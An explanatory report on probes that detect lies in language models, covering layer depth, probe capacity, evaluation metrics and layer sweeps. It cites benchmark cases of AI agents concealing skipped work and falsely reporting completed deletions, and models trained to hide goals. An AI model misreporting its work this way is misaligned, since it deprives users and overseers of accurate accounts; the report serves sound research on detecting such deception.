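# How layer depth and probe capacity affect the detection of lies and other internal states in language models

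## What a probe reads and how its performance is measured

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it turns a prompt into a reply. The probe uses only those numbers to predict whether the model is in some state, such as lying. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the simplest kind to study what the middle layers of a neural network contain. Probes are of interest for lie detection because they take little compute to run and do not rely on the model's self-reports.

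Anyone who trains a probe has to choose which layer or layers it reads and its capacity, meaning how complex a function it can compute from them. In the networks that Alain and Bengio studied, the classes became easier to separate with each deeper layer, which they attributed to training, because it forces the last layer to separate them. A language model's last layer is trained to predict the next token, not to separate lies from honest answers, so the best layer for detecting lies has to be found by experiment. Most of the experiments use lies that researchers instructed or trained a model to tell, and models may represent lies that arise in other ways differently.

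### The residual stream and depth

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as two additions. If hₗ₋₁ is a token's vector as it leaves layer l−1, then layer l computes:

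u = hₗ₋₁ + attention(hₗ₋₁ and the vectors of earlier tokens)

hₗ = u + feedforward(u)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the latest token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

Since each step adds to the vector instead of replacing it, hₗ is a running total of the original token and everything the layers up to l have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. Information that one layer adds persists until a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information by adding the negative of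 what an earlier layer wrote. A probe at layer 40 can therefore pick up a signal that layer 15 produced, so a good score there does not show that layer 40 computed anything relevant. The probe can also miss a signal that was plain at layer 15 if a later layer has removed it.

In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream for one token after one layer. An 80-layer model processing a 500-token transcript produces 40,000 activations, and the simplest probe reads one of them.

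Models differ in their number of layers, so a layer number alone doesn't show how far through a model the layer is. Depth is the layer number divided by the total number of layers, so layer 22 of 80 is at 27.5% depth. Layer 27 would be at 28% depth in GPT-3, which has 96 layers, and at 84% in a model with 32. Depth puts models on one scale, but two models may not do the same work at the same depth.

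### A linear probe at work

A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps the resulting score z to a value p between 0 and 1, which can serve as an estimated probability that the model is lying.

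Suppose activations had only three numbers and training had produced w = (0.8, 0.5, −1.0) and b = −0.2. For the activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6. Adding b gives a score of 0.4, which the sigmoid converts to p = 0.60, weakly indicating a lie. For h = (0.5, 1, 1.5), the sum is −0.6, the score is −0.8 and p is 0.31. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers.

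The probe's weights usually come from logistic regression. The researcher collects activations from responses with known labels and adjusts w and b so that p is high for lies and low for honest answers. The language model stays frozen. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), for example, trains only a logistic probe for each layer to study whether models encode the direction of cause and effect.

A linear probe measures an activation's position along one direction, so changes perpendicular to that direction do not affect its score. For instance, adding (1, 0.4, 1) to either activation in the example leaves the score unchanged, because 0.8 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 0. Nonlinear probes, such as a small network with a hidden layer, can combine several directions.

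### Which tokens the probe reads

Each token in a response has its own activation at each layer, so using a probe means choosing a token position as well as a layer. One common choice is the last token. Tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the last token's activation is the only one that can contain information from the whole response.

A probe can also score every token and take the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its baseline linear probe as the mean of w·h over all the tokens. Averaging can hide a short lie in a long honest text. If four tokens score −1 and a fifth scores 3, the mean is −0.2 while the maximum is 3. Taking the maximum would catch the fifth token, but a single odd token in an honest response could also cause a false alarm, and longer responses make this more likely.

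The probe can also read a reply to a follow-up question. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked models whether they had lied in their last message and trained a probe on the activation at the yes or no answer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) often write the reply themselves. After a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" they insert "Yes." in one copy of the transcript and "No." in another, and subtract one probe score from the other. The false reply is "Yes." if the original answer was a lie and "No." if it was honest, so the sign of the difference indicates whether the original answer was a lie. Anything about the topic or wording that raises both scores equally cancels out.

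Asking the model a follow-up question about its own honesty changes what the probe measures. The probe then reads the model's activation as it answers that question, which may not carry the same signal as when the model wrote its first answer.

### What the label means

A probe learns whatever distinction its training labels draw. "Lie detection" covers at least four distinctions: whether the statement is false, whether the model believes it to be false, whether the model is lying, and whether the model intends to deceive. Even in simple cases, some of these can be true while others are not.

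| What the model does | Statement is false | Model believes it false | Intends to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Sydney as Australia's capital because it has the fact wrong | yes | no | no |
| Names Sydney to mislead the user, knowing that it is Canberra | yes | yes | yes |
| Names Sydney because the user asked for a wrong answer | yes | yes | no |
| Names Canberra to mislead the user, wrongly believing that it is Sydney | no | yes | yes |
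| Reports the work it finished and leaves out the work it skipped | no | no | unclear |

Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie when it is false and the model believes it is false, which covers the second and third rows. They note that everyday usage normally also requires an intent to deceive, which would leave only the second row. Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They accept that such a statement can happen to be true, so the fourth row also counts under their definition. They do not try to detect intent or true but misleading statements.

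The last row resembles a case in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing everyday office and shopping tasks under pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add songs to a playlist and remove others. It gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, and reported only the additions. Zhang and colleagues label this concealment. They judge whether a report misleads the user given what the agent had seen and done, not what the agent intended.

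The hard part of identifying a lie is knowing what the model believes, since nobody can look that up. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. For example, a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Cooney and colleagues point out that it may still believe this, but it may also have come to believe the new claim, or have learned to repeat it automatically without believing it.

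Hollinsworth and colleagues deal with this by laying down three kinds of evidence, any one of which is enough to say that a model believes something:

- The transcript contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result that states it.
- The model asserts it when asked neutrally, and stops doing so once some pressure or incentive enters the prompt.
- The model performs well on training data that it could only have learned by taking the claim as true.

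A falsehood is contextual when the first kind of evidence establishes the model's belief, so the transcript alone is enough to label the statement. In one AgentDecept run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries in a mailbox, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. By this definition, the report would be a contextual falsehood, because the transcript records the failure.

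All other knowing falsehoods are introspective. The standard example is a model's denial that it has a hidden goal. The denial is a lie only if the model has the goal, so no reader could tell from the text alone whether it is a lie. Falsehoods about well-known facts fall in between, and Hollinsworth and colleagues call them pseudo-contextual. The evidence that a model believes these facts comes from its training, but practically every competent model has learned that Paris is in France, so the label hardly depends on the model.

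Contextual labels do not depend on which model produced the text, so researchers can build one large dataset and reuse it for every model they probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts this way, and probes trained on them also detected many introspective falsehoods. But a good score on contextual falsehoods is weaker evidence about belief, because a probe could achieve it by detecting contradictions between two parts of a transcript.

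### Measuring performance

A probe outputs a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Recall is the share of lies that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that do.

Suppose a probe gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest answers scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three lies, a recall of 2/3, and wrongly flags one of the four honest answers, a false-positive rate of 1/4. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers correctly passed, here (2/3 + 3/4)/2, or about 0.71. It weights both classes equally regardless of their size, and guessing would score 0.5.

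AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer. The example contains twelve such pairs, and the lie scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 again means guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the probe ranks honest answers above lies more often than not.

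The two measures can give very different results. Cooney and colleagues tested a single-layer linear-probe design on models they had trained to hide a goal or a piece of knowledge. Its median AUROC was 0.75, but its median balanced accuracy was 0.52. The scores still helped distinguish lies from other answers, but the threshold had been set on ordinary chatbot responses and was wrong for these models.

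For monitoring, the most useful measure is usually recall at a fixed false-positive rate. This is the share of lies that score above a threshold chosen so that only, say, 1% of honest responses trigger an alarm. In the small example, a threshold that allows no false alarms catches one lie in three. The false-positive rate has to be low because honest responses vastly outnumber lies in normal use. If 100 responses in 100,000 are lies, a 2% false-positive rate produces about 2,000 false alarms, or twenty for every lie.

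AgentDecept shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positives at a low false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect falsification, an explicit claim that the record of the agent's actions contradicts, and tested it on 37 runs with falsification and 295 without. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught all of the positive runs at a 5% false-positive rate, but only 56.8% at 2% and 18.9%, or 7 of the 37, at 1%.

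A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect little at a low false-positive rate, because AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 2% make up only one-fiftieth of that range. A detector with zero recall below a 2% false-positive rate and perfect recall above it would have an AUROC of 0.98, but it would be useless to anyone who could tolerate only 1% false positives.

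AgentDecept recall is measured on 37 positive runs, so each one changes it by almost three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues counted recall per run but false alarms per turn. Runs on the benchmark average 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm can exceed the stated rate. Gemini wrote the reports, but the researchers replayed its transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed activations from that model's layer 27. The result therefore concerns how one model represents another's misleading report, and provides little evidence about what Gemini represented while writing it.

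Recall also depends on how the researcher sets the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported at least 96% recall at a 1% false-positive rate for a well-known probe. The released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average score. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the probe and set the threshold on response averages, recall on the same role-playing test fell to 73.2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their 1% thresholds on the honest steps of the test they were scoring, which guarantees a 1% false-positive rate on that test. Someone deploying the probe would have to set the threshold in advance on other data, and the actual false-positive rate could then be higher or lower than 1%.

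## Why detecting a state and locating it call for different probes

A researcher who wants to catch lies can judge probes by their recall at a tolerable false-positive rate. Recall is not enough to find where the model represents the lie, because the layer at which a probe first succeeds depends on the probe's capacity as well as on the model. A powerful probe can succeed at an earlier layer by doing some processing that the model itself only does a few layers later.

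### Information about a label cannot grow with depth

A language model computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before. Let Rₗ stand for all the activations after layer l, one for every token in the transcript, and let Y be a label such as "lie" or "honest". Then:

I(Y; Rₗ₊₁) ≤ I(Y; Rₗ)

The mutual information between activations and a label is the number of bits by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the label for someone with unlimited computing power. Under the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about a label but cannot add any. The activations after layer 30 are computed from those after layer 10, so if the later activations determine whether a response is a lie, the earlier ones do too, although extracting the answer from layer 10 may take far more computation.

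Probe accuracy often rises with depth, even though later layers receive no new information about the input. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, the error of linear probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw image data, which contains more information but is much harder for a person to interpret. A rise in probe accuracy from one layer to the next therefore shows that the label became easier for the probe to read, not that it first appeared there.

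The argument depends on two conditions. First, Rₗ must include every token position, whereas most probes read only one. The last token of an answer may contain no information about the system prompt at layer 0 but a lot at layer 20, so a rise in accuracy at that token can mean that information moved there from other tokens in the transcript.

Second, the model has to be the same throughout the dataset. Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a model to hide a goal, leaves another copy alone, and collects the same denial from both. If the training did not change the token embeddings, the two copies have identical activations at layer 0, and no probe could tell the lie from the honest denial there. Later activations differ because the weights differ. For introspective falsehoods like this one, information about the label does grow with depth, because it enters through the weights rather than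 the text.

When both conditions hold, there may be no loss of information either. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) assumes that BERT, an early language model, never gives two tokens in different contexts exactly the same vector. It follows that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts also lead to different hidden states in current models, even though some components discard information when taken alone. Mutual information would then be the same at every layer, so plotting it against depth would not help locate a state.

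### Usable information can grow

What changes with depth is how much of the information a limited observer can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure this by fixing a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. In the notation used here:

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any predictor in V can achieve from R

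I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that are not given the activations. It is 1 bit when there are equal numbers of lies and honest responses. If the best linear probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every response, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and the activations hold 0.85 bits of usable information for linear probes.

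If the family V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information and cannot grow with depth, but with a smaller family it can. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain all the information in the plain text, though a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decryption adds no Shannon information but greatly increases the usable information. The layers of a network can similarly make information more usable to a linear probe.

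Training a probe and measuring its log loss on new data gives an estimate of usable information for that probe's family. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. A layer sweep with linear probes tests whether a single direction carries the label, while a sweep with MLP probes, which have a hidden layer of nonlinear units, tests the weaker hypothesis that the label can be decoded, linearly or not.

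### Belief and assertion: a worked example

Let a be +1 if the model believes a statement is true and −1 if it believes the statement is false. Let b be +1 if the model asserts the statement and −1 if it denies it. The model is lying when a and b differ.

| Belief a | Assertion b | Lie? | ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | 2 |
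| −1 | −1 | no | 0 |

Suppose layer 10 stores a and b along two separate directions, and the four combinations are equally common in the data. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b plus a constant. The average activation is (0, 0) for both lies and honest responses, so logistic regression sets both weights to zero and gives every response a probability of 0.5. Any other weights would also give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the two kinds of lie get scores of equal size and opposite sign before the constant is added, and so do the two kinds of honest response.

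A linear probe can do better than chance here if its weights are set by hand. If it scores a − b with a threshold of 1, it catches every lie in the second row without any false alarms but misses every lie in the third. No linear probe can catch both sets of lies without false alarms, because a single line cannot separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two.

An MLP probe can separate the lies from the honest responses with two hidden units, one computing ReLU(a − b) and the other ReLU(b − a), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Their outputs add up to 2 for every lie and 0 for every honest response, as the last column of the table shows, so a threshold of 1 classifies every response correctly.

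Suppose the feed-forward step of layer 11 contains the same two units and adds their sum to the residual stream along a third direction. A linear probe at layer 11 can also reach perfect accuracy by putting all its weight on that direction. The information usable by a linear probe has risen from 0 bits to 1, although the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

A researcher testing each layer with linear probes would report that the lie first appears at layer 11, while a colleague using MLP probes would report layer 10. These results are consistent. Layer 10 contains features that a small nonlinear network can combine to detect the lie, and by layer 11 the model has combined them into a form a linear probe can read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding carries a lot of total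 information but little usable information.

Probes with more capacity detect the lie at earlier layers. If the model looks up the relevant fact at layer 7, a small MLP probe cannot detect the model's belief before that layer. A probe as large as the model, trained on enough data to have learned the same facts, could do its own lookup from the token embeddings and would place the lie at layer 0. "The first layer that represents the lie" is therefore defined only relative to a specified set of probes.

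The example also depends on all four combinations being present, because a line can separate any three of them. Suppose the model believes every statement in the dataset to be false. Then a is always −1, the model lies whenever it asserts a statement, and a linear probe can succeed at layer 10 by using b alone. A researcher would wrongly conclude that layer 10 represents lying as a direction, when the probe has only detected assertion.

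Instructed lies easily produce this kind of dataset. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines the extreme case, where a model lies exactly when instructed to deceive, so the labels for the instruction and the lie are identical. Less extreme cases are nearly as bad. If honest and deceptive instructions are equally common, and the model lies 5% of the time under the honest one and 90% under the deceptive one, the two labels agree on (95% + 90%)/2, or 92.5%, of responses. A probe for the instruction would look like a good lie detector, and its best layer would be the one where the instruction is easiest to read.

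### Control tasks and the case for simple probes

The dispute over how much capacity a probe should have began in research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high score shows that a representation encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. They probed ELMo, a language model with two context-sensitive layers, for parts of speech such as noun and verb.

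Their test is to train a second probe of the same design on a control task. Each distinct word gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
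|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that the probe used its extra capacity mostly to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout did not, although it was then the most popular way to restrain a probe.

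They also noticed that the large probe often mistakenly labelled names ending in "s", such as the "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They suspect that the probe detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined the two itself, although the model had not. The MLP probe in the lie example likewise combines belief and assertion itself, but in that case the combination happens to be right.

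Hewitt and Liang advise researchers who want to locate a state to prefer linear or small probes and to report the control score at each layer, because that score can reverse the ranking of layers. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but linear probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input words, so a probe there may rely more on recognising the word. For detection, low selectivity is a reason for caution but doesn't rule a probe out. On the harder task of finding each word's grammatical parent, the MLP probe scored 92.3% against 89.0% for the simpler type, and Hewitt and Liang accept that one might choose an MLP probe to capture such nonlinear features.

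Hewitt and colleagues later compared layers more directly by training one probe on the input word's vector alone and another on that vector together with the layer's activation. The difference in performance between the two probes measures what the layer adds to the input word. In the later layers of the twelve-layer model RoBERTa, only the part-of-speech information already available from the input word faded, although part-of-speech information as a whole had seemed to fade. A study of lies could similarly supply the instruction to both probes, as long as the dataset contains enough responses in which the model disobeyed.

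Selectivity also has weaknesses. The control score is meant to measure the probe, but it also depends on the layer. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task at ELMo's first layer and 65.2% at the second. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that extracts labels with a prompt scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. A possible explanation discussed in the paper is that the representation can still contribute to the control score even when the labels are random.

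Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, which recur thousands of times, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. This problem applies to lies, which are properties of statements or whole responses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the way to check whether high accuracy comes from the probe's capacity.

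One solution is to randomise the labels over whatever does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when the researchers patch them in. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control gives every activation at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, and probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. In a lie dataset, the recurring unit might be the scenario or the question.

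### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain, any probe gives a lower bound:

mutual information ≥ H(Y) − the probe's average log loss

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the activations. The gap between the two sides is the probe's own error, so a better probe always gives a tighter estimate. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding the property, and there is no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. The same reasoning applies to the mistakes on names ending in "s": the MLP probes were more accurate overall, so they would mislead a researcher less often.

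This is sound advice for building a lie detector, because its users need it to flag lies correctly and have no reason to care whether the model or the probe did the last step of the computation. However, the bound applies only to data like the test data. A probe that recognises familiar scenarios can score well on such data and still fail on new kinds of lie.

The argument is self-defeating when the goal is to locate a state, as Pimentel and colleagues largely acknowledge. Their own theorem implies that a perfect probe would find as much information in BERT's activations as in the sentence itself, so we would learn only about language, not about BERT. They recommend studying how easily information can be extracted instead. Hewitt and colleagues start from the same theorem and conclude that mutual information was never the right quantity to measure.

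The experiments in the same paper show how far real probes fall short of perfect ones. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLP probes for each estimate and kept the best. In Basque, the best probe on BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while the best probe on simple word vectors, which ignore context, left 0.29. Perfect probes could not produce this result, because BERT's vectors determine the word and therefore its simple vector. The researchers attribute such results to limited training data, so even the best probe measured only what it could learn to extract from its examples.

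### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe predicts labels and how much effort that takes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, since a label to which the probe gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. But Bob does not have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

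There are two ways to calculate the total number of bits. The variational code directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and weights that need little precision take fewer bits. In the online code, Alice sends only the labels, in blocks. She sends a small first block uncompressed, and she and the receiver train the same probe on it, so she doesn't need to send the weights. She then uses the probe to compress the next block, and both sides retrain after each block. The total is smaller when the probe can learn from few examples.

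In a set of 1,000 responses, half of them lies, each label takes 1 bit to encode without compression. If a probe at one layer needs 100 examples before it works, and each label after that takes 0.1 bits, the total is 100 + 90 = 190 bits. If a probe at another layer needs 500 examples to reach the same quality, the total is 500 + 50 = 550 bits. Both probes would have the same accuracy at the end of training.

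On ELMo, Voita and Titov used the large MLP probes that had shown low selectivity, here with two hidden layers. These are their results with the variational code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control task | Description length, real / control task (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took over 60% more bits to encode. Description length distinguished the two tasks in all ten probe designs tested at that layer, while accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them. Description length also clearly separated layers 1 and 2, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%; with another, they scored 97.38% and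 97.48%.

This makes description length useful for comparing layers. In the belief-and-assertion example, MLP probes would classify perfectly at both layers, but layer 11 should need a shorter code because its rule is simpler. The comparison gives a difference in code length between layers, but it doesn't identify a single layer where the lie begins. Someone building a detector can use the online code to judge how many labelled lies a probe needs at each layer, which matters when labels are expensive. When labels are plentiful, a long code is no reason to reject a probe that performs well on new data.

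Measuring description length still requires choosing a family of probes, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. Belinkov describes a proposal to report accuracy across a range of probe capacities instead of picking one. For lies, this would mean running the same layer sweep with linear and MLP probes. If only the MLP probe succeeds at a layer on balanced data, that layer probably contains features from which the label can be computed, but no direction for the label itself. Neither sweep can show that the model uses the information a probe reads. Showing that requires intervening on the activations.

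## Choosing a single layer

After choosing a probe design, such as a linear probe on the last token of a response, a researcher still has to decide which layer the probe reads. The best layer or depth varies with the model, the training data and the token the probe reads, so each new detector needs its own comparison of layers.

### The layer sweep

A layer sweep trains the same kind of probe at every layer and compares the scores. It has five steps:

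1. Split the labelled responses into training, validation and test sets, run the model over all of them once, and save the activations at every layer.
2. Fit the same kind of probe at each layer on the training set.
3. Score every probe on the validation set and choose the layer with the highest score.
4. Score the chosen probe once on the test set and report that number.
5. Repeat the choice on resampled data to see how much it varies.

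Saving the activations takes little space if the probe reads one token per response. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) probed a model with 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per activation. Saving one token per response at every layer for 2,000 responses would take about 667 million numbers, or 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. Saving every token of 500-token responses would take 500 times as much space.

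The split should keep related responses together in either the training set or the validation set. If the same questions and system prompts appear in both, the sweep can favour a layer where the probe detects the prompt over one where it detects the lie. Cooney and colleagues tuned their probes on 3,000 samples built from ten honest and ten lie-inducing system prompts, then tested them on about 5,000 samples with different questions and 64 new prompts of each kind.

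Activations vary in size between layers, which can distort comparisons even when the same kind of probe is fitted at each layer. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on the squared weights to limit overfitting. If one layer's activations are ten times smaller than another's, its probe needs weights ten times larger to produce the same scores, which makes the penalty a hundred times larger. That layer could then look worse for reasons unrelated to lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid this by dividing each layer's activations by their typical size, measured on 512 training examples. Kumar instead chooses the penalty strength separately for each layer, using only the training set.

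The last step is to bootstrap the choice of layer, which shows whether the best layer scored highest by chance. The researcher draws responses from the validation set at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. The researcher then rescores every layer, records which one scores highest, and repeats this thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded layers is an interval for the best layer. If each question has both an honest and a lying response, the researcher should draw the two as a pair.

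This version keeps the trained probes fixed, so it misses variation that comes from the training data. Refitting the probes on resampled training data would include that variation but takes much longer. A faster check is to repeat the choice on a few training sets. *HalluTracer* (2026), a method for predicting whether a model's answer will be truthful, does this with five training folds and counts the distinct layers chosen. In one case on the HaluEval2 benchmark, it chose three different layers across the five folds, most often layer 18.

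### Why choosing on the test set inflates the score

Scoring every layer on the test set and reporting the best result, instead of choosing the layer on a validation set, gives a score that is too high on average. Each layer's score depends both on how good the probe is and on which responses happen to be in the test set, so picking the highest score favours layers that did well by chance.

Suppose a researcher trains one probe on each of a model's 60 layers and none learns anything, so each is right half the time in the long run. On a test set of 100 responses, each probe's accuracy would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the 60 scores were independent, the highest would average about 61.5%. If the researcher reported that score, they would be wrongly claiming to have a weak lie detector.

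Scores from real layers are correlated. Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so probes at neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.9, the highest score would average about 54%. Using 1,000 test responses instead of 100 would reduce the bias by about as much, even if the scores were independent.

The bias also makes comparisons unfair. Trying a probe at 60 layers and keeping the best result gives it an advantage over a text classifier that is tried once. A 62-layer model also has an advantage over a 26-layer model, though a smaller one. Trying three probe types at each of 60 layers raises the number of attempts to 180. Cooney and colleagues searched over layers, three probe types and the settings of each type, and the breadth of such a search is a good reason to do all of it on separate data.

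When a researcher chooses the layer with the highest validation score, that score is still biased upward because it is the maximum across layers. The test score is the one to report, because the test set played no part in the choice. It stops being unbiased if the researcher sees a disappointing test result and goes back to try another layer.

### Where the best layers fall

Early work compared only a few layers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of two models with 32 layers each. They expected the last layer to be mostly occupied with predicting the next token and the early layers with low-level features of the input, so they tried the middle layer and four later ones. Their dataset contained 6,084 statements on six topics, and they tested each classifier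 on a topic left out of its training. These are the average accuracies for one of the models, OPT-6.7b:

| Layer | Depth | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 65.2% |
| 20 | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| 24 | 75% | 68.9% |
| 28 | 87.5% | 65.1% |
| 32 | 100% | 64.5% |

Layer 20 did best on four of the six topics, while layer 24 was slightly ahead on chemical elements and scientific facts. The true peak could lie anywhere between layers 17 and 23, or before layer 16, where Azaria and Mitchell did not test. The experiment also concerned the truth of statements given to the model, so it does not show which layer is best for detecting the model's own lies. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the same method but sweeps across layers instead of testing a short list, and chooses the layer with the highest AUROC on a held-out development set.

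The claim that deception is easiest to detect about two-thirds of the way through a model comes from Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*. They studied four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, plus 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and US foreign policy. Linear probes then used the activations at the last token to distinguish the two kinds of argument.

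Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked at about two-thirds depth, and declined slightly towards the end. The smallest models never reached 70%, while the 7B and 14B Qwen models reached about 80% and the 7B reasoning model about 90%. This is decent evidence about one task in one family of models, but Boxo and colleagues gave no interval for the location of the peak. All six models are also based on Qwen 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between six unrelated models would be.

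Other researchers chose much shallower layers. The best-known example is the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, which reads layer 22 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B (27.5% depth). *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose the layer based on performance on role-playing scenarios in which the model deceives someone.

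The choice of layer matters more for that probe's recall than its high AUROC suggests. Its recall fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold. They note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves found thresholds to be unstable, with small changes, including a different layer, able to change recall a lot. Anyone planning to use a probe at a fixed false-positive rate should therefore compare layers by recall at that rate, using a validation set with enough honest responses to estimate the rate. With only 200 honest responses, a 1% false-positive rate allows two false alarms, so the threshold depends on a handful of responses.

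Von Klinski and colleagues also ran layer sweeps for ten linear probes, including versions of most of the well-known designs, on the same Llama model. The layers they used ranged from 18 to 36, or 22.5% to 45% depth. Probes trained on simple true and false statements used layers 18 and 20, while the follow-up-question probe of Cooney and colleagues used layer 31. Since the model was the same, these differences must come from the training data, the tokens the probes read and how the researchers chose the layer.

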